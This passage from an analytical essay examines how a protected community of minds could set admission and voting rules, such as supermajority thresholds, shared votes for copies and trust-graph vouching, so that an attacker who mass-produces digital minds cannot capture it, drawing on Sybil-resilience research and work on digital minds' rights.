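The drawback is that a single controlled member can block every newcomer, including newborn children and minds that someone else has built. It can also use its veto to bargain, by offering to admit other people's children if they accept its own candidates. An independent member who has resisted every attempt at persuasion might give in to that offer.

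Requiring unanimity works badly in a large set even without an attacker. Suppose each of 1,000 members approves a deserving candidate with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they all approve is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Raising each member's probability of approval to 0.999 raises that chance to only 37%. In practice the list would be nearly closed, with the drawbacks of a closed list.

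Requiring unanimity may not keep an attacker out forever, because it protects the set only while an independent member survives, and it lets one controlled member block every replacement. Suppose the controlled member is a mind on a computer that does not age. It vetoes every candidate for a century or so, until the last independent member has died. Its own vote is then enough for unanimity, and it can admit whoever it likes.

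### Discounting the votes an attacker may hold

A supermajority is a compromise between majority rule and unanimity. In 2019, Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon worked out how large it has to be when some voters are Sybils. According to a later version of Shapiro and Talmon's *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), the three required both Sybil safety, which means that Sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and Sybil liveness, which means that the genuine voters can change it against the will of the Sybils.

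The result is easy to derive. Let s be the share of votes that the attacker controls, and let v be the share of yes votes on a candidate. In the worst case for safety, every controlled vote is a yes. The independent members then supply v − s, and for this to be a majority of them it must exceed half of 1 − s. So the rule must require

v > s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

In the worst case for liveness, every controlled vote is a no. The most that the independent members can supply is 1 − s, and they can reach the threshold only if

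1 − s > (1 + s)/2, which means s < 1/3.

The algebra is the same whether the controlled votes come from fake accounts or from real minds that vote as their maker intends.

In a set of 1,000 members where an attacker controls 200 (s = 0.2), a threshold of more than 60% means a candidate needs at least 601 yes votes. If all 200 controlled members vote yes, the other 401 votes must come from the 800 independent members, which is a majority of them. If all 200 vote no, the independent members can still admit a candidate, but they need 601 of their 800 votes, so even when the rule works, the attacker can force them to reach a majority of just over 75%.

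*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same threshold by adding imaginary votes for the status quo and then applying ordinary majority rule. With 200 controlled members, the designer adds 200 imaginary no votes, so a majority of the resulting 1,200 votes is at least 601. The imaginary no votes cancel the controlled yes votes, leaving the decision to the independent members.

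A designer usually has to choose the threshold without knowing s. Write t for the threshold, so that a candidate needs more than a share t of the votes. The same algebra shows that safety holds while s is at most 2t − 1, and that liveness holds while s is below 1 − t:

| Threshold (more than) | Largest controlled share at which safety holds | Liveness holds if the controlled share is below |
|---|---|---|
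| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |

A two-thirds threshold keeps both properties for the widest range of s. A designer who worries more about capture than about a frozen list might set it higher, but it would be a mistake to set it so high that a hostile tenth of the members could block all admissions.

Safety in this sense guarantees only that a majority of independent members approved the candidate, and they may still be mistaken. But the threshold does remove the advantage that controlled votes gave the attacker. In the earlier 1,000-member example, an attacker with 250 members fell only 25 votes short on an average candidate. At 62.5%, the right threshold for an attacker with a quarter of the members, the shortfall is 150 votes.

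### When members stay at home

The derivation assumes that everyone votes. Meir and colleagues consider this a major limitation and cite a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. An attacker's voters have no reason to abstain, so low turnout raises the attacker's share of the votes.

Suppose half of the 800 independent members don't vote, while the attacker casts all 200 of its votes. If admission takes more than 60% of the 600 votes cast, a candidate needs 361, so the attacker needs 161 independent votes. That is about a fifth of the independent members, and a minority even of those who voted. The designer could instead require more than 60% of the whole membership, which counts every absent member as a no. But a candidate would then need 601 votes, and only 600 were cast, so nobody could join.

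No other rule avoids this problem, because Meir and colleagues prove that adding imaginary votes for the status quo is the best available method when any genuine voter might be absent. They get better results if the people who vote are a random sample, and better still if those who don't vote pass their votes to the active voter whose views are nearest their own. Both remedies depend on the attacker being unable to influence who votes. A creator that can persuade members to approve its candidates could presumably also persuade some of its opponents not to vote.

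### The bound that the rule has to maintain

The supermajority result assumes a limit on s. In an ordinary vote, something outside the vote, such as an electoral register, can supply that limit. But admission decisions change s. This makes the argument circular, because the rule is safe only if its own past results have kept s low enough.

Suppose that, in the set with 200 controlled members out of 1,000 and a fixed threshold of 60%, a majority of the independent members sincerely believe that the attacker's next candidates can suffer, and vote to admit them with full voting rights. Each admission satisfies the definition of safety. After 200 admissions, the attacker holds 400 of 1,200 votes, which is the one-third limit. After 334, it holds 534 of 1,334 and can block any candidate, even one that all 800 independent members support. Its own candidates then need only 267 independent votes,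 down from 401 for the first. After 1,001 admissions, it holds 1,201 of 2,001 votes and can admit candidates without any independent votes.

The designer could raise the threshold as s rises, but would first have to measure s. If members could tell which newcomers were controlled, they could refuse them the vote instead. Guessing high is risky because too high a threshold makes it easier for a few controlled members to block every newcomer.

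In *Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Expansion*, Poupko, Shahaf and colleagues (2019) look for conditions under which an online community can grow while keeping attackers below one third. They use the pattern of trust between members to limit whom the community admits. They say this cannot succeed without some assumption about the attackers' power. Their key assumption is that honest people tend not to trust corrupt ones.

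So the one-third result is best read as a target. A designer can use it to find how low another safeguard must keep s, and which threshold to use if that safeguard works. The simplest safeguard is to protect newcomers without giving them a vote, because admissions then leave s unchanged.

### Members who look ahead

The calculations so far treat each vote as a judgement of one candidate, but members who know that newcomers will vote have a reason to think further ahead. *Voting for Voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) models a society that holds an election for new members at the start of each of k periods. The founders and the candidates are fixed, members may support as many candidates as they wish, and one vote is enough to admit someone. Members care about whom they share the society with over time. The paper points out that they may delay admitting someone they like because of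 how that person might vote, or hurry to admit someone they don't like because they need that person's vote.

An invented example shows how this can happen under a rule that requires at least half the votes. Two of a set's five members want to admit Yusuf, and three do not. Everyone likes another candidate, Xenia, but she supports Yusuf. If she joins, Yusuf has three votes out of six and gets in. His three opponents therefore have a reason to vote against Xenia, even though they like her. If there were only one election left, they could safely admit her, because she would never get to vote. Yusuf's two supporters have a reason to back anyone who would vote for him, however unpleasant.

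Members can help prevent capture by anticipating how newcomers will vote. A member who suspects that one maker's minds will all vote together can refuse to admit the tenth, even if she would have accepted it on its merits. In the earlier terms, such refusals lower the chance that an independent member approves an attacker's candidate.

But it hurts the candidates. Xenia has done nothing wrong, but if membership brings protection, her opponents deny her that protection because of how she might vote. The attacker can look ahead too, and it can design candidates whose future votes it knows, while independent members have to guess. The model of Barberà and colleagues does not include this, because its candidates are fixed from the beginning. Separating protection from the vote removes most of members' reason to vote strategically about protection.

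### Protecting the threshold itself

A good admission threshold achieves little if members can easily change it. Suppose admission requires 60% but a simple majority can amend the rules. The attacker with 200 of 1,000 members needs 401 independent votes to admit a candidate directly, but only 301 to lower the threshold to 50%, and the same 301 supporters can then admit the candidate. The effective threshold is therefore the lower of the one for admission and the one for amending the rules.

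The amendment rule needs the same protection, or the attacker will change it first. A designer can avoid endless rules about rules by writing one amendment rule that also applies to itself. The rule should also cover everything else that affects the result, including whether absent members count and who has a vote. If the designer calculates the threshold from an estimate of s, whoever controls the estimate controls the threshold and could bring back simple majority rule by reporting s as zero.

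An attacker can also benefit from raising the threshold. With a tenth of the votes, it could block every newcomer under a 90% threshold. It might persuade members to adopt one by appealing to their fear of capture, much as promoters of the Peerage Bill appealed to the memory of Oxford's twelve peers. One defence is to require any change in the threshold to meet both the current threshold and the proposed one. Moving from 60% to 90% would then take more than 90% of the votes. In a set of 1,000 members, 200 of them controlled, at least 701 of the 800 independent members would have to agree, even if every controlled member voted for the change.

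This makes mistakes hard to undo. If members adopt a 90% threshold and later regret it, they need more than 90% to lower it, so a tenth of them can block the change. Making the threshold impossible to change is simpler and stops the attacker from lowering it by a vote, but the right threshold depends on s, which may be very different in fifty years. A fixed threshold also gives more power to whoever can alter the system that enforces it, since they could change the threshold without asking the members.

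Amendments also need a limit on s. Poupko and colleagues list changes to a community's parameters among the decisions that require attackers to stay below one third. A set that has already passed that limit may be unable to pass a repair, because the controlled members can vote against it.

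## Deciding who may vote on newcomers

A supermajority threshold works only while the attacker's share of the votes stays below a known limit, and each admission can raise that share. But an agent can join the protected set without getting a vote, so a designer can hold down the attacker's share as the set grows by choosing who votes.

There are four main options. Every protected agent could have an equal vote. Only the original members could vote. Copies and descendants could share their ancestor's single vote. Or newcomers could get protection at once and a vote some years later, or never.

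The 1,000-member example shows how much depends on this choice. The attacker starts with 286 members, independent members approve its candidates 30% of the time, and a candidate needs half the votes. Suppose the attacker gets 10,000 copies or descendants of its members admitted to the set, while nobody else joins and nobody dies.

| Who votes | Attacker's votes | All votes | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
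| Every protected agent, equally | 10,286 | 11,000 | 93.5% |
| Original members only | 286 | 1,000 | 28.6% |
| Copies and descendants share one ancestral vote | 286 | 1,000 | 28.6% |
| Newcomers vote after a wait | 286, then 10,286 | 1,000, then 11,000 | 28.6%, then 93.5% |

The 10,000 minds get in under all of these rules. At first the attacker's average candidate gets just enough votes, so about half succeed. With equal votes, the odds soon rise to near certainty, and the attacker needs barely more than 10,000 submissions. If newcomers add no votes, the odds stay about even and the attacker needs about 20,000. That is a small obstacle for someone who can produce minds by the thousand. Shared votes therefore protect the electorate but don't limit the size of the protected set, so a night watchman would still have 10,000 more citizens to guard.

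A stable electorate is more useful when combined with a higher threshold. With the attacker's share fixed at 28.6%, the formula (1 + s)/2 gives a threshold of 64.3%, or 644 votes out of 1,000. The attacker's average candidate then falls 144 votes short, and this gap is the same after 10,000 admissions as after none.

### Equal votes and mass-produced minds

With equal votes, every agent that the system protects has the same say in who else it protects, and no member belongs to a lower class. Newcomers gain the most from this, along with anyone who can make newcomers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2020) describes how digital minds, which run on computers, could multiply until they formed an enormous supermajority. Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights.

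This would not obviously be wrong, since a democrat would usually say that 10,286 of 11,000 protected minds should get what they want. The objection has to be that these voters are expressing their maker's will, so that one party has in effect voted 10,286 times.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer all their propositions very tentatively, but the argument for this one is hard to rebut. If each person has one vote, and people can produce any number of persons who will vote a certain way, whoever produces the most such voters wins. Preventing that requires changing either how many votes each person has or how many such voters people can produce. Making the minds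 less reliable supporters would also work, but someone would have to enforce this on their makers, which is a way of regulating creation.

Regulating the creation of digital minds keeps votes equal and takes nothing from any existing mind, but it requires somebody to know what is running on other people's computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor privately owned machines that can house digital minds, partly to stop owners from abusing the minds inside. They suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime it finds and then discards its memories of everything else.

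The regulation would also have to be strict. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a 2026 paper, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person duplicate itself once a year. The AI population could still double every year and grow a thousandfold in a decade. In the example, if copies joined automatically with equal votes and only the attacker's members copied themselves, those members and their copies would hold 1,144 of 1,858 votes after two years. Schwitzgebel also considers imposing humanlike burdens and delays on AI persons when they reproduce, though he grants that this might seem needlessly restrictive to them.

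### Whether a mind's origin should affect its vote

The alternative is to change the votes, which gives some minds less say than others because of how they came to exist. That looks like discrimination, and Bostrom and Shulman themselves propose a principle against it. Under their principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one grew up from a baby and the other is a copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, add that people who create such a being would probably owe it more than they owe a stranger.

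Bostrom and Shulman reconcile the two ideas by separating moral status from treatment. They write that there could be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat two beings of equal status differently. For example, they suggest that copies made through illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This would reduce the incentive to make such copies and limit the consequences if someone made them anyway.

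The exception covers only political power, not protection, so it fits only a set in which the two are separate. It also assumes a law against mass replication, so a designer who relied on it would have to regulate the creation of agents as well as voting. The exception would also penalize the copies, even though they broke no law.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) test whether such measures are fair by asking whether people would accept them for humans. They predict that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's needs. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They could, for example, make the creator share a vote with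 the copies. If people would accept that for themselves, it may be acceptable for digital minds too.

This argument is more convincing for copies than for new minds. A woman who copies herself can agree beforehand to share her vote, and both she and the copy will remember agreeing. A mind that an engineer built from scratch has no such memory, and neither does the copy of someone who never wanted a copy. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the crimes that could happen unseen inside a computer.

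### Only the original members

The simplest way to keep created voters out is to let only the founders vote. An attacker can then make a million minds without gaining a vote. But the founders keep permanent control over admission, and every later child, copy and built mind is protected but cannot vote on who else is admitted.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss a related privilege, in which humans keep power over digital minds that outnumber them. Some philosophers think a community may favour its own members over outsiders who deserve just as much. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. A founders' electorate differs somewhat, because it could include AI systems and would exclude human children. That might make it fairer between kinds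 of mind, but few parents would like their children to be excluded.

It also becomes less safe as founders die. Suppose the attacker's 286 members run on computers and do not age, while the 714 independent members are human. The attacker can then gain a larger share of the vote without creating or persuading anyone. It reaches the one-third limit after 142 of the humans have died and holds half the votes after 428 have died.

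Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting outnumbered humans by creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to uphold an arrangement in which humans live well too. An attacker would use the same method of creating voters who support a chosen outcome, though here the outcome is one humans would like. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether there is something objectionable about engineering minds to consent.

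A founders' electorate could last longer if each founder left her vote to one successor. The number of votes would stay at 1,000 however many copies were made. Shared voting extends this idea to people who are still alive.

### One vote for each ancestor

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, proposed such a rule in a 2023 post, *3. Uploading*. An upload is a digital copy of a person, detailed enough to think and behave as she does. Dearnaley argues that uploads would want what humans want and would resent being slaves or second-class citizens, so they need rights. But he counts only the original biological individual. If uploading destroys her brain, the upload inherits her vote. If she survives, she shares it with the upload and any further copies.

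This rule benefits people who never copy themselves, because nobody can dilute their votes by duplicating. It leaves copies worse off, since they have to share votes. In the example, 10,286 minds share 286 votes, so each has about a thirty-sixth of a vote.

Dearnaley would also divide a person's rights and moral worth among her copies, which a protected set should not do. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If they are right, hurting two copies is worse than hurting one. Two copies can each have half a vote, but each needs her whole boundary protected.

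Dearnaley leaves open how to divide the vote between a person and their copies, and a careless choice would let the copies capture it. Suppose Anna makes one copy, which falls under an attacker's influence and makes 98 more. If all 100 versions share equally, Anna keeps a hundredth of her vote and the attacker controls the rest. Letting the 100 decide by majority is worse, because the attacker then controls the whole vote. It would be safer for each copy to take its share only from the mind it was copied from. Anna would then keep the half she had after making the first copy, and the other 99 versions would divide the other half. The rule should also require her consent before any copy gets a share, or a thief who copied her could take half her vote.

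A shared vote also requires a record of who came from whom. A maker could disguise a copy by changing its memories and personality, then present it as an unrelated mind. The safest response is probably to protect minds of unproven ancestry but not let them vote. The designer then does not need to inspect every computer to keep the vote safe, though some honest minds with poor records will be denied a vote.

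### Copies that diverge, merge or have children

In *After Alignment* (2023), a dialogue with Dearnaley, Seth Herd calls this rule his biggest disagreement with the series of posts. He says that two uploads who have lived a thousand years since uploading are clearly no longer the same person. Dearnaley replies that anyone who dislikes splitting a vote should not make copies, and that he means the rule to discourage copying. But he grants that the problem is real and calls his proposal a partial solution, a "bandaid".

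An attacker could exploit a rule that gives copies full votes once they have diverged by arranging the divergence, though such a rule seems fairer. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would gain a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. The attacker could also give each copy a different career and different friends while making sure they all still supported its candidates. Different memories therefore do not establish that the copies would vote independently, which is what matters.

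The rule works best when copies can merge. Dearnaley expects that sufficiently similar copies could be merged again, in which case two half-votes would become one vote. Schwitzgebel's 2015 blog post, *how robots and monsters might break*, suggests that beings that can split and merge threaten systems of inviolable individual rights, and the full 2026 paper, *Strange Intelligence*, explains that such systems need stable, countable persons. If every copy had a full vote, a mind could gain votes by splitting into a thousand minds on polling day and merging again the next morning, but it would gain nothing if the copies shared one vote.

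Mergers between minds with different ancestors are harder to handle. If the merged mind keeps both votes, an attacker can collect votes by persuading independent members to merge with its own members. If the merged mind gets only one vote, each such merger removes an opposing vote without adding to the attacker's total, which seems less dangerous. But independent members who merged with each other would also lose votes. If 200 of them merged in pairs, the attacker would hold 286 of 900 votes, or 31.8%, and the safe threshold would rise.

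A mind can also have several ancestors without a merger. Schwitzgebel imagines AI couples who have a child by blending their initial settings and adding some random variation, and who raise it slowly to maturity. Under a shared-vote rule, the three would have two votes between them. A human couple's child would get a new vote under Dearnaley's scheme, though the two families might be alike in every way that matters. Making human children share as well would remove the difference, but a person's voting power would depend on how many siblings she had. An only child would eventually inherit two votes, and each of four children half a vote.

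If engineers train a new mind on the writings of all 1,000 members, and every member counts as an ancestor who gives up half a vote, the new mind gets 500 votes. An attacker could use this rule to take votes from opponents by training a mind on their writings. It would be better to take the new mind's share only from the people who chose to make it.

### Minds with no ancestor

An engineered mind may have no ancestor in any useful sense. Its maker could share a vote with it, but the mind would then depend on the maker's voting power forever, even if the two came to disagree.

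Dearnaley argues that wholly new minds could safely have votes of their own only if creating them is not a significantly faster, cheaper or more predictable way to gain a vote than having a child and raising it to 18 to share one's views. Otherwise, people will create minds to pack the vote. He adds that creating them need not be illegal if it is slow, expensive and uncertain enough.

Herd doubts that humanlike reproduction is enough of a safeguard. He says that whichever ideology produces the most voting offspring will control the future, even if it takes a million years. Dearnaley answers that this holds only if the offspring agree with their parents, and Herd concedes that parents have little control over what their children believe when the children have good access to information. Dearnaley grants that people who made AI systems of roughly human ability could probably ensure that the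 systems agreed with them. He also accepts that cheap mass cloning, or very large families followed by mass uploading, would defeat his rule for uploads.

The unpredictability requirement matters most. Under simple majority rule, newcomers help an attacker only if more than half of them vote for the attacker's candidates, so a maker who produces a thousand minds without knowing how they will vote gains little. The cost and speed requirements are easier to check, but a rich and patient attacker can meet both. However, unpredictability is the easiest requirement to fake, because an engineer could make a mind unpredictable about everything except the votes that matter.

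### Protection now, a vote later or never

Giving newcomers protection without a vote partly solves a problem described in *The Full Rights Dilemma* (Schwitzgebel 2023). Schwitzgebel thinks people may soon build AI systems that might be persons or might be far from it. Treating these systems as persons risks sacrificing real human interests for entities with no interests worth the sacrifice, but not treating them as persons risks wronging them grievously. Withholding only the vote avoids the worst wrongs and keeps systems that may not be persons out of the electorate. The solution is only partial because protection can also require sacrificing human interests, and because Schwitzgebel holds that a duplicate without a vote is not fully equal to her original.

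The post *personhood for digital minds is good* favours an arrangement close to this one. Digital minds would take part in markets as legal persons, much as corporations do, and perhaps lobby officials, but they would not vote. It gives the lack of tools against Sybil attacks from copied minds as a reason for caution, so its case against letting digital minds vote could weaken if someone built such tools.

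If the vote comes automatically after a fixed wait, the attacker only has to plan ahead. When its 10,000 minds finish waiting, the attacker's share of the vote jumps from 28.6% to 93.5%. Schwitzgebel's example is a rich AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. He thinks 18 years would be too long a wait for minds that are already adult, but that seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, could still lead to political chaos after a few elections. A delay can still serve as a probation period, but it does not limit how many created minds eventually get the vote.

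Current voters could instead hold a second vote on whether each newcomer is independent enough to join them. But they have a reason to reject even independent newcomers. Robert Goodin, in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), observes that each new voter reduces the power of existing votes. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* expressed the hope that men who gained the vote would help others to gain it too. Middle-class men gained the vote but were slow to extend it. In a protected set, the attacker's members would also vote against independent newcomers, so some newcomers might never gain the vote.

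These rules can be combined. A new mind could begin with a share of its maker's vote and later apply for its own, with a high threshold for approval. It would have some say while it waits, but that say would come out of its maker's voting weight until other members trust it enough to approve a separate vote.

### Counting every sentient being

Some people would object that all these restrictions leave out beings that can suffer. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues against coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under it, a superintelligent AI system would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. Moret compares counting only humans with counting only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built the system. In each case, outsiders' interests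 matter only as far as insiders happen to care about them. He takes factory farming as a sign that humans may not care enough about other species. He would therefore include every present or future being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient.

This is a good argument for a wide protected set and a reason to be wary of any narrow electorate, but it is harder to turn into an equal vote. A squirrel cannot judge a candidate, so Moret would have the AI system model what the squirrel would want if it could think much better. Whoever builds that model would have great influence over the squirrel's vote. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) also notes that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient. If each insect had a vote by proxy, human votes would hardly count, because insects vastly outnumber people.

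Moret recognizes that created minds could take over his system. If the AI had to satisfy all the beings that will exist after it acts, it could create vast numbers of minds with simple wishes, satisfy those, and neglect everyone else. Moret therefore has the AI count only the beings that exist when it makes each decision. Newcomers count from the moment they exist, but the AI decides whether to create them based on what the beings already included would want after careful reflection. He expects those beings to foresee the danger and refuse.

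This in effect requires consent before creation instead of before admission, which should stop the AI system from making its own voters. It does less to stop other makers. If someone secretly builds 10,000 minds, they already exist by the time the AI finds them, and under Moret's rule they count at once. The AI would have to prevent secret creation, which again means watching what people do with their computers.

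### Who chooses the first voters

All of these electorates start from a founding list, which the members' own consent cannot produce. The boundary problem, as political theorists call it, is the question of who should take part in which democratic decision. Goodin quotes Frederick Whelan's remark that democratic outcomes partly depend on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to the community.

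Theorists have mainly looked for a principle that could settle membership without a vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But an admission decision affects the candidate more than anyone, so the principle would let candidates vote on their own admission. An attacker could then submit 10,000 candidates at once, who would outvote the 1,000 members before being admitted. Future people are also affected, and in another chapter of Bowman's collection, Gustaf Arrhenius imagines "guardian angels" who vote in their interests. He finds that some versions of the principle then lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. That view can favour creating vast numbers of minds, which an attacker would also want to do.

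Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a law should have a say in making it. A constraint on a powerful AI system would restrict anyone who wanted to use that system against a member, so this principle also implies a very large electorate. Goodin finds that people tend to abandon it once they see how far it would extend the vote. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, who also contribute to the collection, write that neither principle rules out AI voters as such. But they think AI systems would first have to meet standards both as agents and as beings that matter morally, and they are unsure whether any ever will.

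The designers have to choose the founders, and people can reasonably dispute their choice. If only founders vote, or if descendants share founders' votes, the choice has lasting effects. An attacker with 286 of the 1,000 founding votes keeps at least 28.6% of the vote for as long as no independent newcomer gets a new vote. As a precaution, the designers could admit as founders only those who existed on some date before the plan became public, so that nobody could have created minds to gain founding votes.

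A large founding list helps even more. If every living human is a founder, an attacker needs to control more than two billion of them to hold the same share. The attacker could still get its candidates in by persuading independent members to approve them, because neither shared votes nor a large founding list makes those members harder to persuade.

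## Requiring members to vouch for candidates

Under a vouching rule, admission depends on which members support a candidate as well as on how many do. Researchers usually study such rules with a trust graph, in which each member is a point and each act of vouching links two points. Someone who builds 10,000 minds can quickly have them all vouch for one another, but he can't make an independent member vouch for any of them. Computer scientists use the term "attack edge" for a link between an honest member and someone who vouches, or will vouch, for Sybils. If attack edges are rare, they form a bottleneck between the attacker's creations and everyone else, and a designer can limit the influence that passes through it.

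Researchers developed these methods to deal with false identities. Real minds that vote as their maker intends may make friends more easily than fake accounts do.

### How scarce links limit an attacker

SybilGuard, a defense from 2006, has had many successors. According to Prost, SybilGuard and the later system SybilRank both assume that honest members are well connected to one another and that few links join them to the Sybils. Both systems spread trust outward from known honest members by short random walks, which follow a randomly chosen link at each step.

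Suppose 1,000 honest members have 20 links each, and 50 of those 20,000 links are attack edges. A walk that starts at an honest member has a 1 in 400 chance of crossing to the Sybils at each step, so a ten-step walk crosses about 2.5% of the time. Adding a million more Sybils would not change that figure. So the members these walks reach often are probably honest.

According to *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011), SybilGuard and three similar systems assume that attackers can create unlimited Sybils and links among them, but can form only a limited number of links to normal users, who are unlikely to accept strangers. The introduction to Yu's tutorial in *Distributed Computing Column 43* gives the same reason for optimism, that someone with many identities will find it hard to get many honest users to befriend them all.

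Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation score is Sybil-proof, so these systems start from members whom someone already trusts. On a trust graph, a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of links, not on who anyone is. An attacker could make one Sybil for each existing member and link the Sybils in the same pattern. A symmetric score would then rate the most respected member's double as highly as the original.

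Starting from named members makes it possible to tell real members from Sybils, because the attacker can copy the pattern of the members' links but can't turn its Sybils into those people. In a protected set, the founders are the obvious people to start from. The founding list then determines both who has the first votes and whose trust counts, and someone will have to choose replacements as the founders die.

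### Counting votes through trust links

Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed SumUp, a system that limits how many votes Sybils can cast even though it doesn't identify them. Such a system would suit a protected set in which created minds may deserve protection, because they could all stay in the set while the system limited their combined vote.

In SumUp, votes travel along trust links to a trusted user called the vote collector. If each link can carry only one vote, an attacker with 50 attack edges can cast at most 50 votes, however many Sybils it has. But this limit also blocks honest votes, since a collector with ten links could receive only ten votes in total.

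SumUp solves this by giving more capacity to the links near the collector. The collector sends out a number of tickets. Each user who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest equally among users one step further away. A link can then carry one vote, plus one more for each ticket that passed along it. Links beyond the point where the tickets run out can carry only one vote each, so an attack edge far from the collector lets through only one vote, while honest votes from many directions can still get in. The system starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number until the votes collected are fewer than half the number of tickets.

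Tran and colleagues tested this on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr and on a synthetic network of 3 million users. They added ten attackers to each network and gave each attacker links from ten random honest users, making 100 attack edges. SumUp counted about one false vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. It counted more than 90% of honest votes when under 1% of honest users voted, and more than 80% when a tenth did. An earlier system, SybilLimit, let through about 30 false votes per attack edge on the YouTube network.

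The result depends on where the attackers are. In a worst-case test, one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, and the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. When the collector marked votes as false, SumUp reduced the capacity of the links that had carried them. After one round, the attacker could cast only 97 votes, and after 12 rounds SumUp had removed 90% of the attack edges.

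SumUp also produced suggestive results on past votes from Digg, a site where users voted on news articles. With Digg's founder as the collector, it counted fewer than half of the votes for about 0.5% of the articles that Digg had marked as popular. Tran and colleagues inspected samples of these suspicious articles and found advertisements and articles with many votes from accounts registered that same day. But in a third to a half of the sampled cases they found no obvious attack, and nobody had a list of the real Sybils to check against. Interviews with people who manipulated Digg suggest that they usually promoted ordinary or even good articles for paying customers. Someone trying to capture a protected set might likewise put forward candidates who deserve protection, which would make the attack harder to notice.

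An admission vote would be harder for SumUp than a vote on a news article. The limit of one vote per attack edge assumes that only a small fraction of users vote. If everyone votes, the theoretical limit per edge grows with the logarithm of the number of users. The corrections also need a collector who can tell that a vote was wrong. Tran and colleagues recommend that a collector acting for everyone give only objective feedback, for example on votes for a corrupted file. Members who disagree about whether a mind can suffer have no objective way to tell which votes were wrong.

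### When a community can grow safely

SumUp counts votes in a community that already exists. Poupko and colleagues ask how a community can admit newcomers without letting the attackers' share rise, which is the safeguard that a supermajority threshold needs. Their theorem uses four quantities:

- Conductance measures how narrow the graph's tightest bottleneck is. For any division of the members into two groups, count the links between the groups and divide by the number of links held by the group that holds fewer. (A link between two members of the same group counts twice, because both hold it.) The conductance is the smallest result that any division gives.
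- Solidarity, a, sets a minimum number of links. Every member must have links within the community to at least a share a of the largest number of links that anyone has.
- The attack-edge share, g, is the largest share of honest members' links that go to Sybils or their accomplices.
- The attackers' share, b, is the largest share of the membership that Sybils and their accomplices may make up.

Choose any limit b up to 1/2 − 1/n, where n is the number of members at the start, and suppose that the attackers' share begins at or below b. If the community admits a newcomer only when the resulting graph satisfies

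conductance > (g/a) × (1 − b)/b,

then the attackers' share never exceeds b.

The proof compares how many links there must be between attackers and honest members with how many the honest members allow. Take a set of 1,000 members in which nobody has more than 100 links and everybody has at least 50, so that a = 1/2. Suppose g is 5% and the conductance is above 0.2. If 400 members were attackers, they would hold at least 20,000 links, so the conductance would require more than 4,000 links between them and the honest members. But the 600 honest members would have at most 60,000 links, of which at most 5%, or 3,000, could go to attackers. So there can't be 400 attackers, and the same argument rules out any share above one-third.

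With b = 1/3 and a = 1/2, the right-hand side simplifies to 4g. If 5% of honest members' links are attack edges, the conductance has to exceed 0.2. At 12.5% it would have to exceed 0.5, which is essentially the maximum for a large graph, so the guarantee ends there. It ends sooner in practice, because few graphs come near the maximum. Poupko and colleagues calculate that a typical random graph in which everyone has 100 links has a conductance of at least about 0.4. With that conductance and a = 1/2, rearranging the condition gives these limits:

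| Share of honest members' links that are attack edges (g) | Guaranteed limit on the attackers' share (b) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 50% |

The theorem relies heavily on honest members' ability to recognize attackers. If they chose whom to trust at random, the share of their links going to attackers would equal the attackers' share of the membership, so g would equal b. The required conductance would then be (1 − b)/a, which is more than one half whenever b is below one half, so no large graph could satisfy the condition. To stay below one-third in the example, honest members must link to attackers less than a third as often as they would by chance. The mathematics can't show whether they distrust corrupt people that strongly.

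The community can choose a and the minimum conductance, but it can only estimate g and b. Poupko and colleagues suggest checking random members, and then their neighbours, to see who is a Sybil or has vouched for one. An inspector who checked created minds this way might report that g is zero, because none of them is a false identity.

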